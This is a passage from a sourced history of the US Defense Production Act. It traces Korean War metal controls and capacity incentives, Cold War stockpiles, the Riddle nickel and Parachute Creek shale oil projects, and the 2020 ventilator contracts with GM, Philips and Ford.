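The first version of the Plan left civilian manufacturers to compete for whatever metal remained. Bell reports that they could not compete with defense firms, and that Wilson extended the Plan to consumer industries. The Office of Defense Mobilization's *Summary Statement No. 2*, a secret paper from 1952, explains why controls had to extend beyond military orders. Supplying the armed forces was relatively simple, because anyone could identify a military order. It was harder to supply the railroads, power stations and mines that defense production depended on, and harder still to divide the remainder fairly.

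By the spring of 1952 the three metals were easier to get, and officials were discussing how to relax the Plan. Because the Plan only allocated metal, the extra supply had to come from new capacity.

### Who paid for new capacity, and under which law

The government wanted private firms to build most of the new capacity with their own money, and it offered several incentives. The largest was a tax break that did not come from the DPA.

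Firms normally deducted the cost of a factory from their taxable profits over its working life, often 10 to 25 years. If officials certified a plant as necessary for defense, the owner could deduct the certified part of the cost over five years. For a $10 million plant with a 20-year life, the normal deduction was $500,000 a year. If the full cost was certified, the deduction rose to $2 million a year for five years. At a 50 percent tax rate, the owner paid $750,000 a year less in tax for those five years and $250,000 a year more for the next 15 than under the normal schedule. The total tax was the same, but the delay worked like an interest-free loan from the Treasury. If tax rates fell after the first five years, the firm also paid less in total.

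The legal basis for this measure was section 124A of the tax code, which Congress added in the Revenue Act of 23 September 1950 (Vawter 1983, *Industrial Mobilization*, a National Defense University history). The Office of Defense Mobilization credited the measure to the DPA, an understandable mistake because the mobilization agencies issued the certificates and used them alongside their DPA powers.

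| Inducement | Legal source | Scale by January 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year tax write-off | Revenue Act of 1950 | About $25 billion of investment, some 60 percent of it eligible for the faster deduction |
| Guarantees of bank loans | DPA, Title III | More than $2.1 billion |
| Direct government loans | DPA, Title III | More than 225 loans, worth over $300 million |
| Purchase commitments | DPA, Title III | Mainly for metals and minerals |

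The figures for the tax write-off come from the January 1953 economic report, archived by the American Presidency Project, and those for loans and guarantees come from Vawter. The tax write-off covered far more investment than the DPA's loans did, but the sums measure different things, so they don't show how much investment each incentive added.

Purchase commitments suited mines, where the main risk was that prices would collapse before the owner recovered the cost. Truman created the Defense Materials Procurement Agency for this work on 28 August 1951 in *Executive Order 10281* (Truman, 1951), citing the DPA among his authorities. To open new domestic copper deposits, the government promised to buy the entire output at a floor price for a period of years if nobody else did. It also allowed the fast write-off on about 75 percent of the cost and lent several million dollars. One project could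 therefore receive support under both the DPA and tax law. Much of the resulting metal came after 1953.

Firms rushed to claim the tax break. By August 1951 officials had approved 3,328 applications covering $6.3 billion of plant, and late that year they suspended the program for 60 days to set priorities. They did not begin to judge applications against goals for how much capacity each industry should add until 1952.

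Firms would have built some of these plants anyway. The Office of Defense Mobilization said that the write-off had led to an unexpectedly large expansion, but it thought that optimism about future business had mattered at least as much as military orders and government incentives. The pattern of investment suggests that the government influenced where the money went. Between 1951 and 1952, spending on new plant and equipment rose by 2 percent across all industries, but by 29 percent in iron and steel and 81 percent in nonferrous metals, which include aluminum and copper. Metal allotments also steered investment, because firms needed steel to build. Commercial builders cut back until late 1952 for this reason.

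### Aluminum and steel

Aluminum had one of the most ambitious goals. American capacity was 750,000 tons a year in 1950, and planners wanted to double it to 1.5 million by mid-1954. They later raised the goal to 1.7 million. The original deadline was almost four years after the Act and nearly a year after the armistice, so even a program that ran on schedule would have finished too late for the fighting in Korea. Officials were still using DPA money for new aluminum plants in Illinois, California and Tennessee after Eisenhower took office in January 1953. These plants were part of the plan to double the 1950 tonnage, which Bell describes only as a projection.

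Steel started from a much larger base, with a capacity of 100 million tons in 1950 and a goal of 120 million by 1954. Bell writes that steel production shortly after the armistice was 25 percent above its 1950 level. If the mills were already running close to capacity in 1950, their capacity must have grown by about as much, and the industry met its goal roughly on time. Most of the money was private, so the government encouraged the boom more than it created it.

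### What the armed forces received

No single series gives military deliveries for every quarter of the war, but two official sets of figures show the main trend. FRASER (1953), an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has quarterly figures for national security purchases, which cover pay, foreign aid and atomic energy as well as weapons. The Truman Library's *Midyear Economic Report* (1952) gives deliveries of military goods and construction by half-year, and Bell gives a figure for the second quarter of 1952 that makes it possible to work out the first quarter's.

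| Quarter | Security purchases, annual rate ($ billion) | Deliveries in the quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1950 | – | About 1.5 on average |
| 1951, first | 27.3 | About 3 on average over the half-year |
| 1951, second | 34.6 | As above |
| 1951, third | 41.1 | – |
| 1951, fourth | 43.8 | – |
| 1952, first | 46.0 | About 6.7 |
| 1952, second | 49.9 | 8.0 |
| 1952, third | 49.2 | – |
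| 1952, fourth | 50.5 | – |
| Planned peak, 1953 | – | 10.5 |

Deliveries lagged well behind funding. In the fiscal year that ended in June 1951, Congress made $52 billion available for military and related purposes, but the government received only about $9 billion of goods and construction. Part of the $52 billion went on pay and other costs, but the gap is too wide for a shortage of funds to explain the slow start. Wilson called the first nine months the "tooling-up stage" in TIME's *By the Middle of 1953*.

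The volume lag for aircraft, counted from the Act to the planned peak, was more than three years, and the peak came after the armistice. Factories built about 215 military planes a month in the summer of 1950, according to the Aircraft Industries Association's *Annual Report of the President* (1952). They were building more than 800 a month by July 1952, 22 months after the Act, and almost 1,000 by January 1953. In October 1953 the association's president wrote that the industry was "approaching the peak of production" (Ramsey, 1953, *Annual Report of the President*).

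The work of building aircraft also grew more than the number built, because the new planes were more complex than those of World War II. Their electronics took so long to make that some firms started building the components before engineers had finished designing the aircraft.

By mid-1952, factories were making more than 300 M47 medium tanks a month. That was high output for a limited war, but early in the buildup officials had set a goal of enough capacity to make 35,000 tanks a year, or about 2,900 a month. They wanted this capacity for a full-scale war with the Soviet Union and did not plan to use it all at once. The reserve was far from complete in 1952. The plan for the newer M48 called for 2,150 hulls a month in wartime, but officials had approved or proposed capacity for only half of that, and they had delayed building plants while engineers tested a hull made of eleven pieces instead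 of one.

### Machine tools and the steel strike

In 1950, most of the machine tools left over from the Second World War could not cut parts for jet engines, so factories needed new tools before they could make the engines. The machine-tool industry had shrunk after 1945, partly because the government sold off its surplus machines. New orders in 1950 jumped to six times the level of a year earlier, and by the summer of 1951 the industry had a backlog of 22 months.

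The government banned most shipments of machine tools to civilian users and kept toolmakers' workers out of the draft. It also ordered about 87,000 general-purpose tools, worth some $1.2 billion, and promised to take any that private firms did not buy. This let toolmakers expand without waiting for each defense contractor to settle its needs, and by 1958 they had sold all but 400 of the tools to industry. The government lifted the ban in July 1952, although the Senate Select Committee on Small Business's *Machine-Tool Shortages* (30 June 1952) still discussed shortages among small manufacturers.

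A steel dispute in 1952 also threatened output. In March a government board recommended a raise of 26 cents an hour for steelworkers. The companies refused to pay it without a price increase of $12 a ton, far more than price controls allowed. Wilson thought the raise too generous and resigned. In April, with a strike about to start, Truman seized the mills to keep them running.

The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against the president in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman had relied on his own constitutional powers rather than on a law that authorized the seizure. The Court held that those powers were not enough, so a president who wants to direct industry must find the power in a statute. This limit is a little narrower than the one in Bell's summary, which says the president has no constitutional authority to seize private property for national defense. Congress could still authorize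 the taking of property, and Title II of the DPA allowed some requisitions under its own conditions until it lapsed the following year.

The workers struck for 53 days after the ruling. Truman's economic advisers estimated the loss at about 20 million tons of steel, a fifth of 1950 annual capacity. Car production fell from 394,000 in May to 160,000 in July, and stocks for defense plants ran dangerously low despite tighter rationing under the Controlled Materials Plan. But security purchases fell by less than 2 percent in the third quarter, and by September carmakers were building 441,000 cars a month. The strike probably delayed some weapons by weeks or months, but it cannot explain why some goals slipped by a year or more.

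### Slow, or built for a long contest?

The government missed several of its own deadlines. Its goals went well beyond the Korean War, so the armistice is only one of the dates by which to judge them.

| Goal | First target date | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to enter total mobilization | 1953 | 1954 |
| Air Force of 143 wings | 1954 | 1956 |
| Peak output of most major weapons | June 1953 | Aircraft still approaching peak in October 1953 |
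| Aluminum capacity of 1.5 million tons | Mid-1954 | Goal raised to 1.7 million |
| Steel capacity of 120 million tons | 1954 | Probably met about on time |

The Truman Library's *Annual Budget Message Congress Fiscal Year 1953* gives the June 1953 target date, with an exception for some newer aircraft and for weapons not yet in production. That date was less than a month before the armistice.

Critics at the time had good reason to call the effort slow. No one had the authority to run the program until more than three months after the Act became law, and the metals plan took another six and a half months. Both delays are hard to defend as strategy, since officials had a working model from 1943. The machine-tool backlog was also a failure of preparation. Vawter, who admired the program, concedes that the early buildup was relatively slow because firms had to design weapons and build plants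 first.

The evidence for a deliberate choice is what officials said before and during the buildup. In April 1950, before the invasion, NSC-68, a study for the National Security Council, warned that the Soviet Union might be able to deliver a decisive attack by 1954. Wilson's first report, a year later, set out four aims: weapons for current needs, spare production lines for a full-scale war, a larger industrial base and a healthy civilian economy. He published these aims while the program was still tooling up, so they were not an excuse made up after the deadlines had passed.

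The 1952 paper from the Office of Defense Mobilization says officials chose moderate production of current weapons, with more effort on new designs and spare capacity. If the country had frozen its designs and produced as many existing weapons as possible, many would soon have been obsolete. Officials planned for output to rise to a plateau and stay there through 1953 and 1954. The paper also says the economy could support a larger program if military leaders wanted one and the public would pay for it.

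Between the second quarters of 1950 and 1952, annual output grew by almost $40 billion in constant prices and security spending by about $31 billion, so the country rearmed without cutting civilian output as a whole. Security purchases were about 14 percent of national output at the end of 1952, compared with a military share of 45 percent in 1944. The aircraft plants were designed to work mainly one shift a day, with two more in reserve.

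The choice of a long program explains why output leveled off where it did, but it doesn't explain the first year, when officials wanted more than factories could deliver. It also makes later delays harder to judge, because a factory could be on time either because it had sped up or because the government had moved the date. The Pentagon and the Office of Defense Mobilization decided in late 1951 to move the Air Force goal to 1956, and the aircraft makers' own association said this decision was the main reason for where the industry stood against its schedules.

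By January 1953 officials were debating how quickly to finish orders that factories could now fill. If the plants worked at full speed, the armed forces would get their equipment sooner, but the production lines would close. The government chose to stretch out many programs, including those for tanks and trucks, so that more lines would still be running if a larger war began.

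## Cold War purchase guarantees, stockpiles and synthetic fuel

Some of the metal contracts that officials signed during the Korean War ran into the early 1960s. The armed forces could not use everything the new mines and smelters produced, so much of the metal went into government warehouses. In 1981 officials used Title III again to guarantee a price for oil made from shale rock.

### Two stocks of metal

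The national stockpile was the government's oldest reserve. A 1939 law authorized $100 million for it, but officials had acquired only $54 million of materials before the Second World War began, according to the National Research Council's *Stockpile History* (2008). Under the 1946 law that governed the stockpile after the war, officials needed Congress's approval to sell materials that had not become obsolete, but the president could release materials for defense.

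The DPA inventory held metals and minerals that agencies had bought under Title III, often to get new mines and smelters built. The president could sell from it without asking Congress. A supplemental stockpile held materials that the government had obtained by bartering surplus crops.

| Stock, September 1964 | Legal basis | Materials held | Market value | Who approved sales of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
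| National stockpile | Acts of 1939 and 1946 | 89 | $6.0 billion | Congress |
| Supplemental stockpile | Farm trade act of 1954 | 50 | $1.3 billion | Congress |
| DPA inventory | DPA, Title III | 22 | Nearly $0.9 billion | The president |

During the 1950s, officials moved some of the metal bought under the DPA into the national stockpile to help meet its targets. The 1946 stockpiling law let the stockpile take over other agencies' wartime stocks without paying for them, and *50 USC 98c* has a similar rule for surplus material today. After a free transfer, the agency that bought the metal still owes the debt but can't sell the metal to repay it. In the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Production Act Progress Report—No. 45* (1965), a congressional hearing record, officials said the DPA fund would never fully repay the Treasury, partly because some metal had been kept for the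 stockpile.

By June 1965 the stockpile needed little more from the DPA inventory. The inventory was worth $902 million at market prices, but only $42 million of it counted toward stockpile targets. The National Research Council writes that a 1965 law directed officials to merge the stocks, but the Joint Committee on Defense Production still listed them separately after the shortages of 1973 and 1974.

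### How a floor price moves risk

Suppose a mine costs $10 million to open and can produce 10 million pounds of metal a year for five years, at a running cost of 30 cents a pound. Opening the mine adds 20 cents a pound, so the owner needs 50 cents to break even, ignoring interest. The owner thinks the market price is equally likely to be 60 cents or 25 cents for all five years. The government offers a price floor of 50 cents a pound.

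| Result over five years | Price is 60 cents | Price is 25 cents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, no guarantee | $5 million profit | $10 million loss (mine closes) | $2.5 million loss |
| Owner, 50-cent floor | $5 million profit | Breaks even | $2.5 million profit |
| Treasury, 50-cent floor | No cost | $12.5 million cost | $6.25 million cost |

A careful owner would not open the mine without the guarantee, which removes the risk of losing money on the price because the Treasury covers the gap. For a floor *F* and a market price *P*, the guarantee costs the Treasury *F* − *P* per pound when *P* is below *F*, and nothing otherwise.

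The guarantee improves the owner's average result by $5 million but costs the Treasury an average of $6.25 million. The amounts differ because, when the price is low, the guarantee leads the mine to spend 30 cents producing a pound of metal worth 25 cents.

The government can provide a price floor by buying the metal, as it did in many Cold War contracts, or by letting the owner sell to someone else and paying the difference between the floor and the sale price. Recent price floors for rare earths use the same calculation. In either case the Treasury pays only for output, so a floor doesn't provide cash for construction or protect the owner if the plant fails to work.

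### Nickel from contract to surplus

A nickel mine and smelter near Riddle, Oregon, has one of the clearer records among the metals projects. The Defense Materials Procurement Agency, which Truman had set up to buy metals, signed contracts for the project with two Hanna companies on 16 January 1953. Before then, the only nickel the United States had produced commercially from ore mined on its mainland was a small by-product of copper smelting.

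*The Nickel Mountain Project* (1953), an article in the Oregon state geology bulletin *The Ore.-Bin*, describes the contract's terms. The government agreed to buy up to 125 million pounds of nickel, paying at most 60.5 cents a pound after the first 5 million pounds. It also advanced $24.8 million, nearly all of it to build the smelter, which Hanna had until June 1962 to repay. Hanna paid to develop the mine. The contract therefore addressed both the uncertain price of nickel and the shortage of construction money.

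In October 1953 the general manager expected production to start the following summer. The plant produced its first nickel in July 1954 and then ran around the clock, according to the Hanna Nickel Smelting Company's *The Hanna Nickel Operation* (1970). The first nickel therefore came about 18 months after the contract and a year after the Korean armistice.

Hanna could build this quickly because much of the slow work had already been done. Another company had drilled more than 50 holes in the deposit in 1942, and Hanna had spent about three years drilling, trenching and testing the ore before it signed. It also licensed a French smelting process that had worked on similar ore from New Caledonia.

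Filling the full order took much longer than making the first delivery. Hanna planned to mine 1,800 tons of ore a day, with about 25 pounds of nickel in each ton, or roughly 16 million pounds of nickel a year. At that rate, producing 125 million pounds would have taken until early 1962, nine years after the contract.

U.S. officials also bought nickel from Canada on long contracts. According to Statistics Canada, Falconbridge Nickel agreed to supply up to 75 million pounds over nine years in a contract announced in February 1952. In a second contract, announced in April 1953, it agreed to make deliveries until mid-1962. These terms kept the U.S. government committed even if its needs changed.

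Until 1958, officials sized the stockpile for a five-year war. On 30 June 1958 they switched to a three-year emergency and cut the total target from $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion. All but 12 of the 75 materials in the government's stocks were now in surplus. By 1965 officials had authorized sales of nickel from the DPA inventory. In 1969 strikes at the world's two largest nickel producers cut supplies, and that December the president released nickel from the national stockpile for defense production.

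### Buying after the need had fallen

After the targets fell in 1958, officials made few new Title III loans or purchases and canceled as many contracts as they could. They kept accepting metal under the remaining contracts. By October 1965 the DPA inventory had 766,000 tons of aluminum available for release, slightly more than the country's annual capacity in 1950. It also had 51 million pounds of tungsten ore and 2 million tons of manganese ore.

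Some of the manganese the government bought was nearly useless. The standard grade contained 46 to 48 percent manganese, but ore bought in Montana contained only about 25 percent. An official told the Joint Committee that the government might as well leave that ore where it was, and that he did not know how to get rid of it. These purchases would appear as prompt deliveries in a table, although they added no usable supply.

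The government's own estimates of its eventual loss on the DPA programs run by the General Services Administration, which handled materials purchases, rose and fell with time:

| Estimate made at end of June | Expected eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1953 | $614 million |
| 1954 | $1,003 million |
| 1956 | $666 million |
| 1958 | $1,072 million |
| 1964 | $1,409 million |

Most of the expected loss predates the 1958 cut in targets. Much of the later increase was interest on money borrowed from the Treasury, a cost of holding the surplus. In 1962 President Kennedy said he was astonished to find $7.7 billion of materials in the stockpiles, nearly $3.4 billion more than estimated wartime needs. His administration thought suppliers had made huge profits, while others blamed panic buying during the Korean War, according to Bell.

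The surplus also made the government less able to respond to a new emergency. Title III drew on a revolving fund with a borrowing limit of $2.1 billion. By June 1965 the agencies owed $2.06 billion, and officials thought only about $20 million was free for new purchases, although Congress had wanted $100 million kept available for emergencies. Interest added nearly $80 million a year to the debt. In 1974 Congress replaced the borrowing authority with appropriations, so new Title III projects had to wait for Congress to provide money.

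Some of the metal proved useful later. Copper ran short in the mid-1960s, and in 1964 the president released some from the DPA inventory to help firms in difficulty. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the release of 200,000 tons of copper from the stockpile as the Vietnam War used up ammunition. Officials added titanium to the stockpile list in fiscal 1964, and a year later new military uses were making it scarce. A mine that opens too late for one war can still supply the next if the government stores its output, though taxpayers pay to hold the metal until then.

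Standby orders were a cheaper form of preparation. By August 1965 the government had 80 contracts with toolmakers, covering 12,551 machine tools worth $233 million. In an emergency, officials could tell these firms to start production immediately, with the same government promise to buy unsold tools as in the Korean War. This removed most of the delay from arranging contracts and avoided the need to store tools, but the firms still needed time to build them.

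### Oil from shale

During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, which cut off half the Defense Department's oil supply, the president used Title I to make American producers supply the military regardless of their existing contracts. Newspapers were reporting the diversion by mid-November, about a month after the embargo began. That oil was already being produced, but when the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies again in 1979, the government tried to create a new source of fuel.

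Congress passed the Energy Security Act of 1980 along with a renewal of the DPA. The law added energy to the DPA's definition of national defense and created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to finance plants that made fuel from coal, shale and other materials. The law set production goals equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The corporation initially had $16.5 billion available for awards.

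Union Oil's plant at Parachute Creek, Colorado, received its first federal support under Title III. On 29 July 1981 the Department of Energy guaranteed the company $42.50 a barrel, adjusted for inflation, and capped total payments at $400 million, according to GAO's *Plans To Award Additional Financial Assistance To The Union Oil Company* (1984). The plant would heat crushed shale to release oil, and its planned output was 10,400 barrels a day. *Union Oil Company's Parachute Creek shale oil program*, a technical paper from the construction period, gives mid-1983 as the completion date and describes the plant as the first stage of a project that would produce 90,000 barrels a day by 1993.

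Union finished construction in August or September 1983, only slightly late, but could not get the plant to run. The main fault was in the equipment that cooled and removed the spent shale, which came out of the heating vessel at 920 degrees Fahrenheit. Union tried to start the plant more than 40 times before suspending its attempts in July 1985, according to GAO's *Alternative Fuels* (1987).

The first oil left the plant on 23 December 1986, according to *Unocal milestone*, a trade journal notice (Unocal was Union's parent company). This was nearly 65 months after the contract. Construction took about 25 of those months, and getting the finished plant to produce oil for sale took the other 40. In January 1987 Union shipped 80,400 barrels, or about 2,600 a day, a quarter of the planned rate.

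Union had not expected to need the guarantee, because the guaranteed price was slightly below the market price in 1980 and the company thought oil prices would rise. Prices collapsed instead. The Treasury's first payment was $33.80 a barrel, the difference between the guaranteed price of $44.93 and the market price of $11.13. It covered 12,570 barrels and came to about $425,000.

In April 1991 Unocal announced that it would suspend operations at its oil shale plant on 1 June. The plant had produced nearly 4.5 million barrels, equal to 14 months of output at the planned rate. The plant lost $22 million after tax in 1989 and $7 million in 1990, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Unocal to Close Sole U.S. Commercial Oil Shale Plant* (1991). The government had paid $114 million in price support, an average of $25.44 a barrel according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Alternative-Fuel Prospects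 Dim as Unocal Quits Shale*.

Because the guarantee applied only to oil the plant produced, Union bore most of the cost of the technical failure. It budgeted $472 million for the project in 1981 and had spent $961 million by the end of 1986. A loan guarantee would have left taxpayers more exposed. In 1981 the Department of Energy signed one for another shale project, worth $1.15 billion according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. GAO's *The Oil Shale Corporation Loan Guarantee Contract* (1981) found that contract inconsistent with the DPA, which tied the aid to purchases of fuel.

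The DPA probably did little to speed up the first oil production at Parachute Creek. Union had begun construction by early 1981, months before it had a contract, although it may have been counting on federal help. The guarantee mattered more after 1986, when few owners would have kept such a plant running at market prices. Much of the 4.5 million barrels may therefore be due to the Act.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation realized in 1982 that it could not meet the wider program's goals either. In December 1983 it signed a letter of intent to give Union up to $2.7 billion for a second stage, but resignations left its board without a quorum from April to November 1984, so it could not approve the award. The delay probably saved money, since the first plant was still not working. In October 1985 the corporation offered another $500 million to modify the first plant, and GAO later advised against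 spending it. Congress abolished the corporation effective April 1986, eight months before Parachute Creek shipped any oil.

### What set the pace in peacetime

Hanna and Union both completed their plants within about two years of their contracts, mostly or entirely in peacetime. The plants differed much more in how long they took to work.

| | Riddle nickel | Parachute Creek shale oil |
|---|---|---|
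| Federal contract | 16 January 1953 | 29 July 1981 |
| Expected completion or start | Summer 1954 | Mid-1983 |
| First output or shipment | July 1954 | 23 December 1986 |
| First-delivery lag from contract | About 18 months | Nearly 65 months |
| Later operation | Around the clock through at least 1970 | Average output near a quarter of plan; closure set for June 1991 |

Hanna used a proven process on an ore it had studied for years, while Union was trying to run a new process at commercial scale. A war might have brought Union more money and engineers, but it would still have had to find and fix the faults. Planners had reason to expect trouble, because a 1981 Rand Corporation study, which GAO cites, had found that pioneering energy plants tend to cost far more and produce less than planned.

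The lack of a war mattered more for political support. Oil prices fell and Congress lost interest in synthetic fuel before engineers had solved its technical problems. In the metals program, by contrast, long contracts kept deliveries coming after officials had stopped wanting them.

The Reagan administration shifted Title III to smaller defense projects. Bell lists work on composite materials, fiber optics and microelectronics, some of which went into helicopter blades and tank armor. GAO's *Comments on the Defense Production Act* (1983) supported extending Title III but called for Congress to amend it. GAO's *Amending Title III of the Defense Production Act* recommended giving Congress the chance to review each proposal and warned that Title III might not be the best way to obtain some minerals. The administration was already studying whether buying them for the stockpile would be cheaper.

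In 1982, at the president's direction, the government began a related program under the stockpiling laws, instead of Title III, to turn stockpiled chromite and manganese ore into alloys for making steel. Processing started about two years later, in 1984, even though the government already owned the ore. It ran until 1994 and covered about 2.4 million tons. The work took a decade partly because officials wanted to keep American furnaces in business, and a faster schedule would have used up the ore sooner.

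## Ventilators in 2020

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal emergency store of medical supplies, had about 16,660 ventilators ready to send out. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then rushed to sign nearly $3 billion of contracts for more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020). Most of the money went into rated contracts. The first ventilators arrived within weeks. Their makers were mostly building more of machines that already worked, whereas Union Oil had needed years to make a new process work at Parachute Creek.

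### General Motors and Ventec

General Motors (GM) began work on ventilators before the president ordered it to. On 17 and 18 March, a coalition of chief executives called Stop the Spread arranged calls between GM and Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle. GM had people at Ventec's plant the next day, as Krisher (2020) reported in *How GM's ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days*. They first tried to speed up Ventec's own production, and within days GM assigned more engineers to work out how GM could build the ventilators itself.

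On 27 March GM confirmed that it would make ventilators at its electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. About four hours later President Trump invoked the Act, according to Medical Xpress' *Trump invokes defense powers to order GM to produce ventilators* (2020). He ordered HHS to use its Title I powers to make GM accept federal ventilator contracts and prioritize them. The order did not settle the terms, and two days later GM and Ventec still didn't know how many machines the government would buy.

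On 8 April, HHS announced a $489.4 million contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. GAO's later list of rated contracts gives the date as 4 May and the value as $476.1 million, but GAO could not verify all of its award dates. GM was delivering ventilators by mid-April, so the May date is probably that of a revised contract.

| Date in 2020 | Promised total | Delivered total |
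|---|---|---|
| 17 April | – | First shipment at an Illinois hospital |
| End of April | More than 600 | – |
| 1 June | 6,132 | – |
| End of June | Almost half of 30,000 | – |
| August, before completion | – | More than 20,000 |
| 31 August | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The promises for April and the end of June come from a GM announcement in MotorwayAmerica's *First GM-Ventec critical care ventilators ready for delivery* (2020). HHS did not give GAO detailed delivery figures, so it is unclear whether GM met its interim targets.

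Sources also disagree about the date for the 6,132 units. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives 1 June, while the trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design gives the end of June. The earlier date is more likely, because GM expected to have delivered nearly 15,000 units by the end of June.

The contract was signed 12 days after the order of 27 March, the first ventilators were delivered after 21 days, and delivery was complete after 157 days. General Motors (2020) reported that it had completed delivery in 154 days, a count that must start around 30 March. Full delivery took 167 days from the first phone call.

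### Philips

Philips was a major ventilator maker that already had a government order. In 2014 HHS had hired the company to develop a cheap ventilator for the stockpile, with an option to buy 10,000 at $3,280 each. Development ran late, and HHS did not place the order until September 2019. On 21 January 2020 Philips offered to speed up deliveries. HHS took six weeks to reply, and on 11 March it agreed to a contract change that did not require Philips to deliver any ventilators until September 2022.

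These dates come from *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy. It is doubtful that holding Philips to the earlier schedule would have put all 10,000 machines in the stockpile before the pandemic, as the report argues. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not clear the design until July 2019, and the contract allowed nine months from the order to the first 2,500 machines. Even an order placed on the day of clearance would not have brought that first batch until April 2020.

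The White House began talks on a second contract on 17 March. On 30 March, HHS told Philips to proceed, three days before the president named the company in an order under the Act. The contract of 7 April was worth $646.7 million and covered 43,000 hospital ventilators at $15,000 each, plus some accessories. Philips promised 2,500 by the end of May and the rest by December.

Philips had supplied 12,300 ventilators by the end of August, which Philips (2020) described as in line with the contract. If the company also met its May target, the first machines arrived within 59 days of the president's order. HHS canceled the other 30,700, so the time needed to deliver the full order is unknown.

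The contract's schedule seems to have limited deliveries to the government more than factory capacity did. Philips was making 4,000 ventilators a week in July, eight times its output before the pandemic, according to a Washington Post article in the Sun Journal. At that rate it could have made all the ventilators the stockpile received in about three weeks, so most of its summer output probably went to other buyers. The contract's priority rating did not prevent this, because most of the delivery dates fell after August.

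HHS said it canceled the Philips ventilators because the stockpile had enough for the worst crisis it could foresee. The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2020) attributed the cancellation to its own report on the price and estimated the saving at more than $400 million, before any settlement with Philips. HHS was also investigating the deal internally. But it cut orders from two other makers, Vyaire and Hamilton, at the same time, so falling need probably explains most of the decision.

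### Ford and General Electric

Ford had the largest order by number and the clearest delay. The president named its partner, General Electric (GE), in the same 2 April order as Philips. GAO dates GE's $336 million contract to 14 April. The contract required 50,000 ventilators by 13 July, according to *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

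Ford had made fewer than half of the ventilators by the original deadline. About a third of the parts had to come from new suppliers, because nobody had made this model in such large numbers before. HHS extended the deadline to the end of August, and Ford had finished by 1 September.

| | GM and Ventec | Philips | Ford and GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's order | 27 March | 2 April | 2 April |
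| Contract lag | 12 days | 5 days | 12 days |
| First-delivery lag | 21 days | Probably 59 days or less | About five weeks or less |
| Planned volume lag | About 157 days | About 270 days | 102 days |
| Actual volume lag | 157 days | Canceled after 12,300 of 43,000 | About 150 days |

*The US Strategic National Stockpile (SNS) Ventilators in COVID-19*, a 2020 comparison in the medical journal CHEST, classes the GM and Philips models as full-function ventilators and Ford's as a transport device. Airon, the Florida company that designed Ford's model, told reporters that it wasn't meant to be used for more than a couple of hours, according to Univision's *Government paid $336 million for ventilators unsuitable for Covid-19 intensive care units*. Ford's contract therefore added the most units but much less intensive care capacity than GM's.

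### Why the carmakers could convert quickly

GM and Ford saved time by building ventilators that other companies had already designed. GM built a Ventec model that was already on sale, and Ford built an Airon model under a license held by GE. By comparison, the ventilator that Philips developed for the stockpile took almost five years to go from development contract to FDA clearance.

GM's main contribution was its suppliers. Ventec was making about 200 ventilators a month and hoped to reach 1,000 or more, but some of its parts makers could not keep up. GM found replacements among the firms that supplied its car plants. The ventilators needed hundreds of parts and assemblies, which gave a company used to buying in bulk an advantage over a small device maker. GM says Ventec's monthly output rose 80-fold. GM's delivery record implies an average of about 30 times the earlier rate, so the 80-fold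 figure may describe a peak month.

The pandemic had also left carmakers with spare factories and workers. GM staffed Kokomo with more than 1,000 people, a mix of its own union workers and temporary hires. When car production resumed that summer, both companies began winding down their ventilator work, and GM handed the Kokomo operation to Ventec on 1 September. During an economic boom, a president seeking the same help would have to take workers and floor space from profitable products.

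Looser regulation helped Ford in particular because the FDA allowed its ventilator under an emergency authorization, which was faster than normal clearance. The authorization covered only COVID-19 patients.

Even with these advantages, the carmakers did not reach their early forecasts. In March, GM expected to make 10,000 ventilators a month starting in mid-April, but it averaged under 7,000 a month between its first and last deliveries. Using an existing design made the first machines quick to build, but producing them in volume still required parts, training and a new production line.

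### How many of the 181,000 arrived

GAO counted nine rated contracts for 180,906 ventilators, initially worth $2.34 billion. The two carmaker partnerships were to supply nearly 80,000 of them. Officials cited in the summary of GAO's November 2020 report said nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators had arrived by September, but an HHS official cited in the body said only that a majority had.

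The second version is right if deliveries are compared with the original order of about 181,000 machines. HHS had by then cut 30,700 machines from the Philips contract and about 18,000 from Vyaire's, leaving at most about 132,000 on rated contracts. The government had received about 120,000 from all its ventilator contracts by early September, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Will Have Enough Ventilators for Next Wave With New Orders* (2020). That is nearly all of the reduced order but about two-thirds of the original.

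In a smaller purchase, the Pentagon's supply agency began ordering 8,000 ventilators on 26 March, before any customer had asked for them, under existing contracts with four suppliers. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Defense Logistics Agency Contracts for Ventilators* (2020) found that 4,200 reached customers on schedule by August, with no quality problems. The agency canceled 2,161 that nobody wanted, and the rest were due the following winter. According to the inspector general, using existing contracts saved the time needed to negotiate new ones. HHS might have saved some of that time if it had signed such contracts before the pandemic.

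### Would GM have built them anyway?

GM and Ventec said the order changed nothing because they were already working as fast as they could. The dates mostly support them. GM started mass production on 15 April, a week after the contract and less than three weeks after the order. It could not have found suppliers, designed a production process and refitted a plant in a week, so it must have done much of this before it had a federal contract, with its own money at risk.

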